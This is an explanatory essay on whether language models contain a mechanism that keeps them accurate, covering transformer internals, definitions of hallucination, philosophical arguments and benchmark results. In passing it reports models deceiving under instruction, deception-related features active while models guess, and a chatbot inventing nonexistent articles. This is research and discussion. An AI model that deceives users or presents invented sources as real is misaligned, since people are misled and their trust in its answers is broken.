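# Whether language models have a mechanism that explains why they usually do not hallucinate

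## How language models produce answers, and what counts as a hallucination

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It uses the words so far to compute a probability for every possible next word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Most of what they state on everyday subjects is true, but they occasionally invent a legal case or give a wrong birthday in the same confident tone as everything else. Researchers and the press call these errors hallucinations.

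In September 2024 the software consultancy Scott Logic argued in a blog post that no mechanism in a language model keeps it accurate under normal conditions. It therefore rejected the idea, suggested by the word "hallucination", that something which otherwise works has broken down. Judging Scott Logic's claim requires some knowledge of what a model does between receiving a question and producing an answer.

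### From a prompt to an answer

Given the prompt "The capital of Australia is", a language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. Nearly all current language models pass these vectors through a transformer, a stack of layers that share one design but have different learned numbers, or weights. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a fairly ordinary model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

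*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents a language model's computation as a running sum. Each token position has its own vector, called the residual stream. Every layer adds to this vector through two kinds of component.

Attention heads move information from one position to another. At the position of "is", a head assigns a weight to that position and every earlier one, with the weights summing to 1. It transforms the vectors at those positions, takes their weighted sum, and adds the result to the stream at "is". Without attention heads, the vector at "is" would contain no information about Australia.

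An MLP layer (also called a feedforward layer) processes the vector at each position separately. It compares the vector with thousands of learned patterns and, for each pattern that matches, adds a corresponding learned vector. Researchers therefore often describe MLP layers as a store of associations. For example, a pattern like "Australia, capital wanted" could add a vector that favours "Canberra", though in real models several layers probably contribute.

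After the last layer, only the vector at the final position matters for the next token, because that position alone has access to the whole prompt. One more matrix turns this vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities:

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

Here $z_w$ is the logit of token $w$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose, with invented numbers and ignoring every other token, that "Canberra" has a logit of 5, "Sydney" 4 and "Melbourne" 2. Their probabilities are then about 70%, 26% and 4%. If the program picks a token at random with these probabilities, about one run in four will answer "Sydney", even though the model and the prompt are the same.

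Operators can make the choice of token less random. Dividing every logit by 0.5 (a "temperature" of 0.5) raises the probability of "Canberra" to 88%, and always taking the top token removes chance. Neither setting ensures a correct answer. If "Sydney" had the highest logit, always taking the top token would produce "Sydney" every time.

The random draw can affect whether an answer is correct. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that was asked several times what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. It sometimes named the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D.

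To produce an answer of several tokens, the model repeats this procedure, adding each chosen token to its input before choosing the next. An early wrong token therefore becomes part of the input for every token after it.

Researchers can track how a model's candidate answers change from layer to layer by converting a middle layer's vector into token probabilities as if it came from the last layer. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) did this with four open models in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* In one of them, Pythia-6.9B, the top candidate after the first layer was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time after the last layer. Later layers replaced almost 80% of those early candidates. When a factual answer was several tokens long, the first token needed the most layers.

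A wrong candidate can also stay probable across layers. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model is asked for the capital of Washington State. The probability of "Seattle" stays about the same from layer to layer, while the probability of the correct answer, "Olympia", rises only in the higher layers. Chuang and colleagues suggest that "Seattle" stays probable because it is the right kind of word for the slot, and that the higher layers supply the fact that Olympia is the capital.

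### Pretraining and post-training

The weights come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, the model receives a very large body of text and predicts each next token. The penalty for each prediction is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that token is "Canberra", the penalty is about 0.36 if the model gave it a probability of 70%, and about 4.6 if the model gave it 1%. After each batch of text, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty.

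Pretraining produces a base model, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes as an approximation to the distribution of text in the training data. A base model continues documents rather than answering people. Given "What is the capital of Australia?", it may well produce a second quiz question, because quiz questions often come in lists.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good replies, then reward it for replies that people or other models rate highly. The architecture does not change, and the model still produces one token at a time. A reply such as "I don't know", called an abstention, is also a sequence of tokens, and post-training can make it more or less probable.

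Developers often want post-training to reduce hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues note that many remain afterwards. They asked the assistant DeepSeek-V3 for co-author Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

That prompt did not contain the answer, so the model could draw only on its weights. A model's parametric knowledge is the information it can produce from its weights alone. Many systems also put documents or search results into the prompt, which gives the model a second source of information that may contradict the first.

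### Two senses of "hallucination"

A single reply can contain both true and false statements. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, a 2026 paper on training without labelled answers, shows two replies about Australia's capital. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small assistant, gave one correct sentence and stopped. A model trained with the paper's method began with the same sentence, then added that Canberra is Australia's largest city, lies on the northern coast and has more than 3 million people. In fact, Canberra is an inland city in the south-east and is much smaller than Sydney.

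Most people now use "hallucination" to mean a fluent statement that is false. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to anything in a summary that the source document did not support, even if it was true. The meaning shifted towards plain falsehood as models grew more capable and people began asking them questions without supplying a document.

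The two senses usually agree. Liu and colleagues give the example of a news article reporting that a company missed analysts' expectations, and a summary stating that it exceeded them. The summary is wrong in both senses. But an answer can be factually correct and still unfaithful to its source. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a model answering that Google was founded in 1998 when the supplied text gives the year as 2001.

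In an example from Liu and colleagues, a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, but a model asked where Holmes lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A specialist in summarisation might well call that a hallucination, while a specialist in general question answering might not. Liu and colleagues propose requiring evaluators to specify what counts as the truth for the task and which source takes precedence when two conflict. An answer then counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard.

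*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes measuring a model against its training data. For example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 might say that Tokyo hosted the latest Summer Olympics, although Paris has since hosted the Games. The paper does not count this as a hallucination, because the answer matches what the model learned, and because more recent information would correct the error but making the model more willing to abstain would not.

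That distinction is reasonable for someone choosing a remedy, but the answer is still false and would mislead a user just as much. The case also suggests that a false answer need not come from a malfunction, since recall may have worked perfectly.

A broad definition therefore works best here. A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false, or that the text it was given does not support. Some researchers want the definition to include confidence as well. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model does not express uncertainty about it. They examined papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought that researchers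 should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said that their own work had done so.

"Confabulation", which some writers prefer, also has conflicting definitions, even in two papers that share an author, Yarin Gal. Farquhar and colleagues use it for arbitrary wrong answers, which change with irrelevant details such as the random draw. Kim and colleagues use it for questions that a model gets wrong under every rewording and sampling setting they try. The sotorasib answer is a confabulation under the first definition but not the second, because the model sometimes gets it right.

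### Looking inside a model

A language model produces correct and false statements through the same last step, in which it applies softmax and then chooses a token. If the model is completing a sentence about Australia's capital, nothing in this step marks "Sydney" as an error or "Canberra" as correct. The computation before it may still differ. The MLP layers may strongly favour the right city in one run and add almost nothing in another, leaving whichever city name was most common in similar sentences. What happens before the choice is an open question, and answering it requires examining activations, the vectors that a model computes as it runs.

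The simplest tool is a probe. Researchers collect activations from, say, true and false statements, and train a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier succeeds on new statements, the activations contain information about truth, or about something that correlates with truth in those examples.

A sparse autoencoder needs no such labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector using a few features from a large set. Each feature is a direction that ideally corresponds to one recognisable concept. Researchers use sparse autoencoders because models seem to pack more concepts into a vector than it has dimensions, so a single number in the vector rarely means anything on its own.

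Steering and patching change the model's computation. In steering, researchers add a chosen direction to the residual stream, or subtract it, to see whether the output changes. Ferrando and colleagues cite work in which subtracting a "positive sentiment" direction made the generated text negative.

Patching copies an activation from one run into another. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) followed GPT-2 Medium, a small, early model, as it answered a question about the capital of Poland. At layer 18 the leading candidate was "Poland", and the MLP at layer 19 then added a vector that changed it to "Warsaw". When they patched that vector into runs on nonsense strings such as "table mug free China", "Beijing" became the top candidate. Across all the countries and territories tested, the right capital became the top token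 only 21.3% of the time, and in about 37% of cases the patch had no real effect. So the vector carries something like "give the capital", but it works inconsistently.

AUROC measures how well a score separates two classes, such as wrong answers and right ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Farquhar and colleagues scored questions by how much the meaning of a model's answers varied over repeated runs, and reached an average AUROC of 0.79. This means that if one wrong answer and one right answer are picked at random, the wrong one will have the higher variation score 79% of the time.

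### Information that is present and information that is used

A well-known weakness of probes is that they can detect information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use to produce its answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and found many kinds of information in activations, but it cautions against concluding too much from presence alone. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats probes by themselves as clues, and reserves the term "mechanistic explanation" for accounts of internal causes that predict new cases and that researchers can test by intervening.

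Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how much the features a truth probe reads can differ from the features a model's answer depends on. They applied the probe to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, while the model judged factual statements under an instruction to deceive. Using a sparse autoencoder, they listed the features that the probe's direction weighted most and the features that the model's choice between "True" and "False" was most sensitive to. Only 12 of the top 100 appeared on both lists.

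Removing shared features flipped the model's answer on up to 27% of statements, compared with 6% for features on the probe's list alone and 1% for random features. When the features were chosen on one half of the data and tested on the other, shared features still had a larger effect than the probe's own, but the gap was smaller (12.2% compared with 8.5%).

In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy did not improve. These features clearly influence the model's answers, but they may or may not help it answer correctly.

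Interventions can also mislead. Ferrando and colleagues point out that when researchers disable one component, later ones sometimes compensate. A component that normally matters can then appear to have little effect. Crude replacements, such as setting an activation to zero, can also put the model into states that ordinary text never produces, and its behaviour in those states may reveal little about how it answers a question about Australia.

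## The argument that abnormal errors require a mechanism for normal accuracy

Scott Logic objects to the word "hallucination" because it implies that the behaviour is abnormal. The company argues that people imply this whether they use the word for unfaithful summaries, for falsehoods or, as they sometimes do, for nonsense. If hallucination is abnormal, something ought to prevent it under normal conditions, and Scott Logic thinks that nothing does. This objection differs from the complaint, often made by critics of the word, that it makes software sound human.

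### The argument in steps

Scott Logic's reasoning has six steps:

1. Calling an output a hallucination treats it as abnormal behaviour for the model.
2. Systems behave normally when their environment and inputs are normal. If hallucination is abnormal, something abnormal in the environment or the input should explain each case.
3. If hallucination is abnormal, then not hallucinating is normal, and some mechanism in the model should explain why it does not hallucinate under normal conditions.
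4. Often no abnormal condition explains a hallucination. A meaningless change to the prompt, or simply running the model again, can make it go away.
5. No mechanism keeps models from hallucinating under normal conditions, because developers train them to guess the most plausible next word, and not to be truthful or faithful to a source.
6. Hallucination is therefore normal behaviour for a language model, though rare in recent ones, and the word misdescribes it.

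Two everyday examples support steps 2 and 3. If six rolls of a die all come up six, the result is very unusual (a 1 in 46,656 chance), but Scott Logic thinks it needs no explanation. Nothing has gone wrong, and no mechanism in the die rules out such a run. If a picture falls off the wall, something has gone wrong, perhaps because the nail was bent or the string missed the hook. A mechanism normally prevents the fall, since the hook catches the string and transfers the picture's weight to the wall. Scott Logic concludes that a hallucinating model is like the die.

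Scott Logic says people are more like the picture hook. Someone who says something false may be lying, joking or hallucinating in the ordinary sense, but Scott Logic names four things that normally keep people accurate: they have mental models of the world, revise those models in response to evidence, get that evidence through perception, and use language to communicate their models to others. It says a language model, which it describes as "a pile of matrices", has none of these. It concludes that the cases in which a language model hallucinates and those in which it does not are "causally indistinguishable".

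The company also calls the search for the causes of hallucination "wholly in vain" and warns that if businesses expect the problem to disappear, they will invest in applications that cannot work.

The argument is valid, since the first three steps, together with either step 4 or step 5, imply step 6. Whether the steps are true depends largely on what "normal" means.

### Unusual behaviour and malfunction

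"Normal" can mean "usual" or "working properly". Dictionary entries for "function" mix the two. The philosopher Ruth Garrett Millikan begins *Biofunctions* (2002) with definitions that include "the natural and proper action of anything" and "the natural or characteristic action" of a power or faculty. But what a thing characteristically does may differ from what it is supposed to do. Sperm cells, for example, are supposed to fertilise eggs, but nearly all of them fail.

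Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, defines a thing's function by its history. Roughly, a heart's function is to pump blood because it is a copy of earlier hearts that pumped blood, and it exists partly because they did. A heart too damaged to pump has the same history, so it still has that function, which is why it counts as malfunctioning. Millikan argues that definitions which leave out history cannot handle such cases properly. Millikan adds that a thing can also get a function from the device that produced it.

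She also uses "Normal explanation", with a capital N, to mean the account of how earlier things of the same kind performed their function, including the conditions they relied on. Those conditions can be uncommon. For example, a sperm cell relies on an egg being within reach, but most sperm cells never have one. They fail to perform their function, even though there may be nothing wrong with them.

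Training gives a language model a roughly comparable history. Pretraining adjusts the weights to improve next-token prediction, so prediction is the obvious candidate for a base model's function. A base model that continues a quiz with a plausible wrong answer may be performing that function well.

Assistant models also go through post-training, and *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024) lists factual accuracy among the aims of that training, along with coherent language and the avoidance of harmful output. By that standard, a false answer is a failure even if every part of the model worked as usual.

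The philosophers Pantsar and Fabry compare false answers with other computer errors. They think false answers probably occur because training did not pick up the patterns that an accurate answer needed. They consider a hardware defect unlikely, as well as a bug, in which software runs differently from how its programmers intended. On their account, a chatbot responds correctly and relevantly to most prompts because its model detects general patterns, and it makes mistakes when some content does not fit those patterns easily. They regard some mistakes as inevitable, given the amount of text in pretraining and the limited resources for correcting the model afterwards.

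On this account, as on Scott Logic's, a false answer need not involve a breakdown, but this account also gives a reason why most answers are right. The reason is only a sketch, since "detects general patterns" would describe almost any trained system. Still, it shows that someone can accept step 6 and reject step 5.

### One mechanism for right and wrong readings

A simple thermometer, made from a narrow glass tube of water with a scale beside it, shows how a mechanism can explain both success and failure. Above about 4 °C, water expands as it warms, so the column rises with the temperature, but below 4 °C it expands as it cools. Water at 2 °C takes up almost exactly as much space as at 6 °C, so at 2 °C the thermometer reads 6 °C (ignoring small changes in the glass).

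A water thermometer that is right all year in a living room can be off by several degrees in an unheated shed in winter. It isn't broken in the shed and works the same way in both places: the temperature determines the volume of the water, which determines the height of the column. Explaining why the thermometer is usually right requires knowing both how water expands and that people usually keep their rooms warmer than 4 °C.

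Scott Logic could fairly reply that a freezing shed is an abnormal condition, as step 2 requires. But "abnormal" then means "outside the range in which this mechanism works", and nobody could identify that range without first understanding the mechanism. Someone who knew nothing about water would see nothing odd about 2 °C. Similarly, a request for an obscure researcher's birthday looks as ordinary as a request for Einstein's, but a model may be able to answer only the second. The lack of any visible abnormality is therefore weak evidence for step 4.

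Scott Logic's other evidence for step 4 is that rewording a prompt or running the model again often removes the error. If rewording turns a false answer into a true one, the change in wording caused the difference, however meaningless it looks to a person. If the prompt stays the same, the random choice of token may differ, which then explains why a particular run went wrong without anything abnormal having happened. So step 2 is too strong for any system that involves chance.

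"Causally indistinguishable" might instead mean that true and false answers come from the same kind of process. That may well be true, and experiments on how models recall facts bear on it, but it would not establish step 5. The water column is the same height at 2 °C and at 6 °C, so nobody could tell the wrong reading from the right one by examining the tube, yet there is still a good explanation of why the thermometer is usually accurate.

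Even the die has something like a mechanism. It rarely produces six sixes in a row because it is nearly symmetrical, so each face has a probability of about one in six. If someone loads the die so that a six comes up half the time, six in a row will happen about once in 64 attempts. An event can therefore be normal for a system even though its frequency has a cause that people can change. If the same is true of hallucinations, research into their causes could be useful even if none of them is a malfunction.

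Whatever one thinks of the word "hallucination", a model's accuracy also needs explaining in a way that a die's behaviour does not. If a model answers 90 out of 100 four-option questions correctly, for example, the chance of doing at least that well by random guessing is less than 1 in 10<sup>42</sup>.

### The four things that people have

Even if language models lack the four human mechanisms that Scott Logic describes, they may have another mechanism for accuracy. A printed almanac has no mental model of the world, no perception, no ability to revise itself and no intention to communicate. It is still mostly accurate because its compilers had all four and used them. A language model may similarly owe some of its accuracy to the people who wrote its training text.

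The four denials also differ in strength. A text-only model has no senses. But many systems now receive documents and search results in their prompts, so Scott Logic's claim that a model does not gather evidence by any means is too strong. Researchers can test whether a model responds to that evidence by changing the document and seeing whether the answer changes.

Whether a model represents the world depends on what its activations contain and how it uses them. That it consists of matrices does not settle the question. According to the teleological theories described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, what a mental state represents depends at least partly on functions, such as those of the systems that produce or use it. Applying such a theory to a model would require asking what training selected its internal states to do. They might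 still represent nothing, but the reason would not be that the model consists of matrices.

### Training for plausibility

Scott Logic supports step 5 mainly by saying that developers do not train models to target truth. Even if that is so, a model could still contain a mechanism that makes its answers true, because a selection process can produce mechanisms for things it does not directly select for. Natural selection, for example, favours whatever improves reproduction, and it has produced hearts that pump blood. Next-token training favours whatever lowers the prediction penalty, so if supplying the correct capital of Australia lowers it, training can produce components that do so. Finding out whether it has produced them requires examining the finished model.

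Alvin Plantinga's theory of knowledge helps show what is right in Scott Logic's point. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proper Functionalism* explains, Plantinga uses a design plan to describe how a faculty should work. The plan is a set of triples, each specifying a circumstance, a response and a purpose. He holds that a belief has warrant (roughly, what turns a true belief into knowledge) only if the faculties behind it are functioning properly and, among other conditions, the relevant part of the plan aims at truth. A faculty that aimed at comfort could work exactly as planned and still produce comforting falsehoods.

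Next-token prediction also has a purpose other than truth. If most people who write about a subject repeat the same mistake, a model that predicts their text perfectly will repeat it too. The training objective therefore doesn't guarantee truth, but it is compatible with high accuracy wherever the plausible answer is true, and it gives some idea of where to expect errors.

Mácha (2026), in *Language Without Propositions*, gives a stronger argument for step 5. He points out that truth and falsity belong to whole sentences or propositions, and argues that language models represent meaning at the level of tokens. If a model has no internal representation of the proposition that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the truth of that proposition cannot constrain what the model generates. Mácha distinguishes this from the problem that training text and prompts lack reliable labels for what is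 true. Even a model trained only on true sentences might be unable to represent them as true.

Mácha accepts that predicting the next token often leads to accurate answers. The most probable continuation of "The capital of France is" is "Paris", which is correct. He thinks this shows little, because the sentence appears word for word in the training text and the model may just be repeating it. He is more interested in claims that go beyond the training text, where he thinks hallucinations typically occur.

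But repeating sentences from mostly accurate text would itself be a mechanism for accuracy, though not an impressive one. It is harder to say how far a model's accuracy extends beyond such sentences, and whether its activations contain anything that corresponds to the truth of a proposition. According to Mácha's thesis, they do not, and research on internal signals of truth can test that claim.

Scott Logic's description of training also fits pretraining much better than post-training. If developers reward an assistant for correct answers, they are selecting partly for truth, however well or badly that works.

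### Bullshit and its critics

Scott Logic would replace "hallucination" with "bullshit", following the University of Glasgow philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater. They take the term from Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished bullshitters, who do not care whether what they say is true, from liars, who have to pay attention to the truth because they want to conceal it.

In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, the Glasgow philosophers contrast a chatbot with Macbeth, who sees a dagger floating in front of him. Macbeth's eyesight is usually reliable because it connects him to the world, but this time it has failed. They argue that ChatGPT has no such connection to fail. It only produces text that sounds human, and nothing in the process checks whether the text is true. They conclude that it is bullshitting even when its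 statements are true.

Saying that software does not care about something may seem to assume that it could. The Glasgow philosophers try to avoid this assumption by defining two kinds of bullshit, which Wyatt describes in *Output first*. Soft bullshit requires only indifference to truth, while hard bullshit also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. The philosophers conclude that language models produce soft bullshit, and may also produce hard bullshit if it makes sense to ascribe intentions to them.

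This account covers both true and false answers, so it does not have to attribute every error to a breakdown. But it makes a model's usual accuracy more puzzling, because one would not expect indifference to truth to produce so many correct answers. Scott Logic briefly offers an explanation, which is that plausible-sounding things have a good chance of being true. This is the beginning of the kind of mechanism that, according to step 5, does not exist. Scott Logic calls the resulting accuracy accidental, but if plausible statements tend to be true for a reason, the accuracy is better described as a by-product.

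Gunkel and Coghlan (2025), whose objection Wyatt presents, argue that the Glasgow account puts too much weight on the process behind a statement, and they would judge the statement itself instead. Models fine-tuned for correctness appear to track truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it. They still sometimes produce statements that are false, exaggerated or shallow. Gunkel and Coghlan also think that comparing models to human bullshitters makes the models seem too human, because a human bullshitter can at least care about the truth and it is very doubtful that a model can. Mácha similarly argues that a bullshitter could choose to speak truthfully, whereas a model's indifference comes from its design.

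Their remaining complaint is that, on the Glasgow account, everything a model produces is bullshit. Wyatt illustrates this with two cases. In one, ChatGPT lists five recent articles on theories of truth, none of which exist. In the other, Claude reviews a draft paper and finds real flaws in its arguments, which the author then corrects. Most people would call the list bullshit, but not the review. Wyatt does not consider these objections decisive, because a more sophisticated account of the process might distinguish the two cases.

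Wyatt proposes that an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. He builds on *What's Wrong with Bullshit*, in which Cova argues that even claims that track the truth can be bullshit. In an example Wyatt retells, a waiter describes a dish as "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence", and it turns out to be sardines in oil. The name has some connection to the dish, but the customer learns nothing useful from it.

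Judging outputs is a sensible way to decide which ones are bullshit, but it does not explain how they arose. Wyatt recognises this, and leaves open whether a given piece of bullshit comes from gaps in the training data, the architecture or the prompt. He proposes that an entity is bullshitting when it is carrying out a process that produces bullshit more often than not. If most of a model's answers to some kind of question are useful, the process behind them does not meet this definition, and one still has to explain why they are useful.

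Pantsar and Fabry would drop all the mental metaphors. They argue that a metaphor can fail because the two things it compares are too different, because there is no workable way to match their parts, or because the source of the comparison is itself unclear. They think "hallucination" fails in all three ways. Researchers disagree about what human hallucinations are. Hallucinating requires conscious perceptual experience, and there is no evidence that chatbots have it. Hallucinations also occur in perception, whereas chatbots make errors when producing language, which cognitive scientists usually regard as a kind of action.

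They reject "confabulation" partly because chatbots have no personal past to misremember. They also object to "bullshit", arguing that ChatGPT has no agenda that it could mislead anyone about, and that a program doesn't have intentions just because we can describe it as having them. They prefer plain words such as "inaccurate" or "wrong".

Their criticism of the metaphor is persuasive, but it doesn't answer Scott Logic's demand for a mechanism. Calling hallucinations "wrong answers" would not explain why they are less common than right answers.

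### Hallucination or guessing as the starting point

Another view is that models hallucinate all the time. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has said that, in a sense, hallucination is all that language models do, and the interview *how to outwit generative ai* has a section headed "Large Language Models are always hallucinating". A reasonable argument for this view is that a model generates every answer in the same way, and readers later sort them into true and false by comparing them with the world.

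If "hallucination" covers every output, though, another word is needed to distinguish wrong answers from right ones. A model generates both by the same method, but the computation before each token may still differ.

In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander compares models to students taking an exam. Students often guess on multiple-choice questions when they don't know the answer. Few would write "Thomas Edison" every time they were asked who invented something, though Alexander estimates that this would be right about 10% of the time in American history. Even fewer would invent a whole essay on the cotton gin, with a fictitious historian, because the embarrassment would outweigh the tiny chance of success. Alexander argues that models have no such shame, and that their best strategy is always to guess because training rewards correct guesses and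 does not punish incorrect ones.

He therefore asks why models sometimes do *not* hallucinate, rather than why they do. He answers that they hallucinate all the time at first, and that companies then use post-training to reduce the rate to a level they consider acceptable.

Alexander's description of the incentives is a little too simple for pretraining, which heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions. In his example, a text reads "I went out with my friend Mr." and the next word is a surname. A model that put nearly all its probability on "Smith" would be penalized heavily whenever the text had another name. A model does best by giving each surname a probability that matches how often it occurs in such sentences. Guessing happens later, when the program has to choose one surname. His broader point still holds, because pretraining has no separate penalty for false statements and gives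 no credit for leaving a blank.

The claim that models start out hallucinating 100% of the time is also misleading. It is true by definition if "hallucinating" means guessing, but wrong about base models if it means producing falsehoods. GPT-2 Medium, which had no post-training, could produce "Warsaw" when asked for the capital of Poland. Post-training may well explain why an assistant says "I don't know" more often, but an explanation of why it knows that Warsaw is the capital has to begin with pretraining.

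Alexander directly contradicts Scott Logic on one point. He writes that researchers have observed active deception-related features in models while they hallucinate. He takes this to mean that the model is giving its best guess while "knowing" that the guess is probably wrong. If he is right about the features, true and false answers can be distinguished by their causes, at least in the cases researchers have examined. His interpretation is more doubtful, since a feature that responds to deception may also respond to fiction, role-play or uncertainty.

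### Three questions about accuracy

Scott Logic asks for a mechanism that explains why models do not hallucinate under normal conditions. Such a mechanism could either produce correct answers or block incorrect ones. Alexander's reply is mostly about blocking incorrect answers, while Pantsar and Fabry's remarks about general patterns are about producing correct ones, so it helps to treat these as separate questions.

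The *accuracy question* is why a model's answers are usually right. The water thermometer is usually right because water expands steadily enough at the temperatures people usually measure. An answer for language models has to explain why they succeed under ordinary conditions, but it need not identify the cause of any particular error.

The *difference question* is what differs, inside the model or in its input, when an answer is wrong. With the thermometer, the difference is that the temperature has fallen below 4 °C, which the height of the column does not show. A language model has far more internal activity to examine, so some of it might differ when an answer is wrong, even if the text looks as confident as usual.

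The *safeguard question* is whether any part of the model works to stop unfounded answers. The thermometer has no such part, though someone could add a warning light that comes on in the cold. A safeguard in a language model might make the model more likely to reply "I don't know" when it has no information about the person in the question. The safeguard would have to affect the answer. If a model's activations differed whenever it was about to be wrong, but nothing in the model used that difference, the model would still give the wrong answer.

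## When models are right and when they are wrong

How often a model answers correctly depends heavily on the questions, and most tests of factual knowledge deliberately use hard ones. Published error rates therefore overstate how often models are wrong in everyday use. These rates still help identify what makes errors more likely, so they can be used to test Scott Logic's claim that often no condition explains an error.

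### Answers from memory

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, currently tests parametric knowledge with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The company gives each model 3,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, and doesn't let it search. Another model grades each reply as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, is 67, so about 12% of its replies were wrong. The other 9% or so were partial answers or abstentions.

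The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all replies that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. For Fable 5.2 this is more than half (about 12 out of 21). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, 4%. This means that when it does not give the right answer, it almost always abstains or gives a partial one, not that 4% of all its answers are wrong. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, which may be why LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%.

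A model that abstains less often usually gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Anthropic reports this pattern in Claude Mythos 5.1, which abstains less than Mythos 5 on factual questions answered from memory. Its net score was slightly lower, so the additional answers must have been wrong at least as often as they were right.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's report on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, describes another test, an internal set of difficult questions called 100Q-Hard. Mythos Preview answered 60.1% correctly and was unsure about 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, answered 41% correctly.

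All these numbers come from questions chosen to be hard. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, when the company built version 1.1, it removed saturated questions, which no longer separate good models from better ones. Suppose a company starts with 10,000 questions, finds that every good model answers 9,000 of them correctly, and removes those. A good model that answers 79% of the remaining 1,000 correctly would have scored 97.9% on the full set. These numbers are invented and don't estimate everyday accuracy, but they show how much the selection can lower a score.

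Accuracy on hard questions has also improved quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the first version of its test in November 2025, even the best models had net scores only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. Within a year, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-6 Astra at 44 on that version, so developers can evidently change whatever limits a model's accuracy.

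### Right once and right every time

A model may answer a question correctly and then get it wrong on the next attempt. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on questions that are easy for people. Few of the questions test factual knowledge. Most are tasks such as counting mugs in a picture, reading distorted text or putting a list in order.

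Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 136 questions and three close variants of each, making 544 prompts. They ran 18 models six times on every prompt. People working alone got 90.8% of the original questions right. As in the other tests, the models' scores understate their ordinary reliability, because the researchers kept a prompt only if at least one model in a trial group had failed it.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then applied a stricter standard, which required a model to answer a question and its three variants correctly four times each. The same five models averaged 85.8% under this standard. Small differences in single-try accuracy can become large ones, because one wrong answer in the 16 runs counts as a failure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind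 under the stricter standard.

These results can also be used to check Scott Logic's comparison of a hallucinating model to a die. GPT-6.2 Astra was right in 97.8% of single runs. If every run on every prompt had the same independent 2.2% chance of failure, Astra would get all four runs right on about 91.5% of prompts, and at least one right on practically all of them.

| | If every run were equally likely to fail | Measured |
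|---|---|---|
| All four runs right | 91.5% | 97.5% |
| At least one of four runs right | almost 100% | 97.9% |

Astra therefore fails nearly every time on about 2% of the prompts and almost never on the others. Weaker models are less consistent, but their errors are also far from evenly spread across prompts. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest of the 18, was right in 68.7% of runs. If it were equally likely to get every prompt right, it would be right in four runs out of four on 22% of prompts, but it did so on 52.6%. Averaged across the models, about half of the shortfall under the strict standard came from prompts that a model failed all six times, and the rest came from prompts that it sometimes got right.

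Different models also tend to fail on the same prompts. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 runs. The other three prompts in the group led to only 11 failures in total. People who checked the difficult variant found no ambiguity and the same logic as in the others.

A person reading a prompt would often not see why it is difficult for a model. All four human testers solved 86 of the original questions, but at least one model failed at least one run on 60 of these. Models did no better on questions that all four people solved (89%) than on questions that only three solved (93%).

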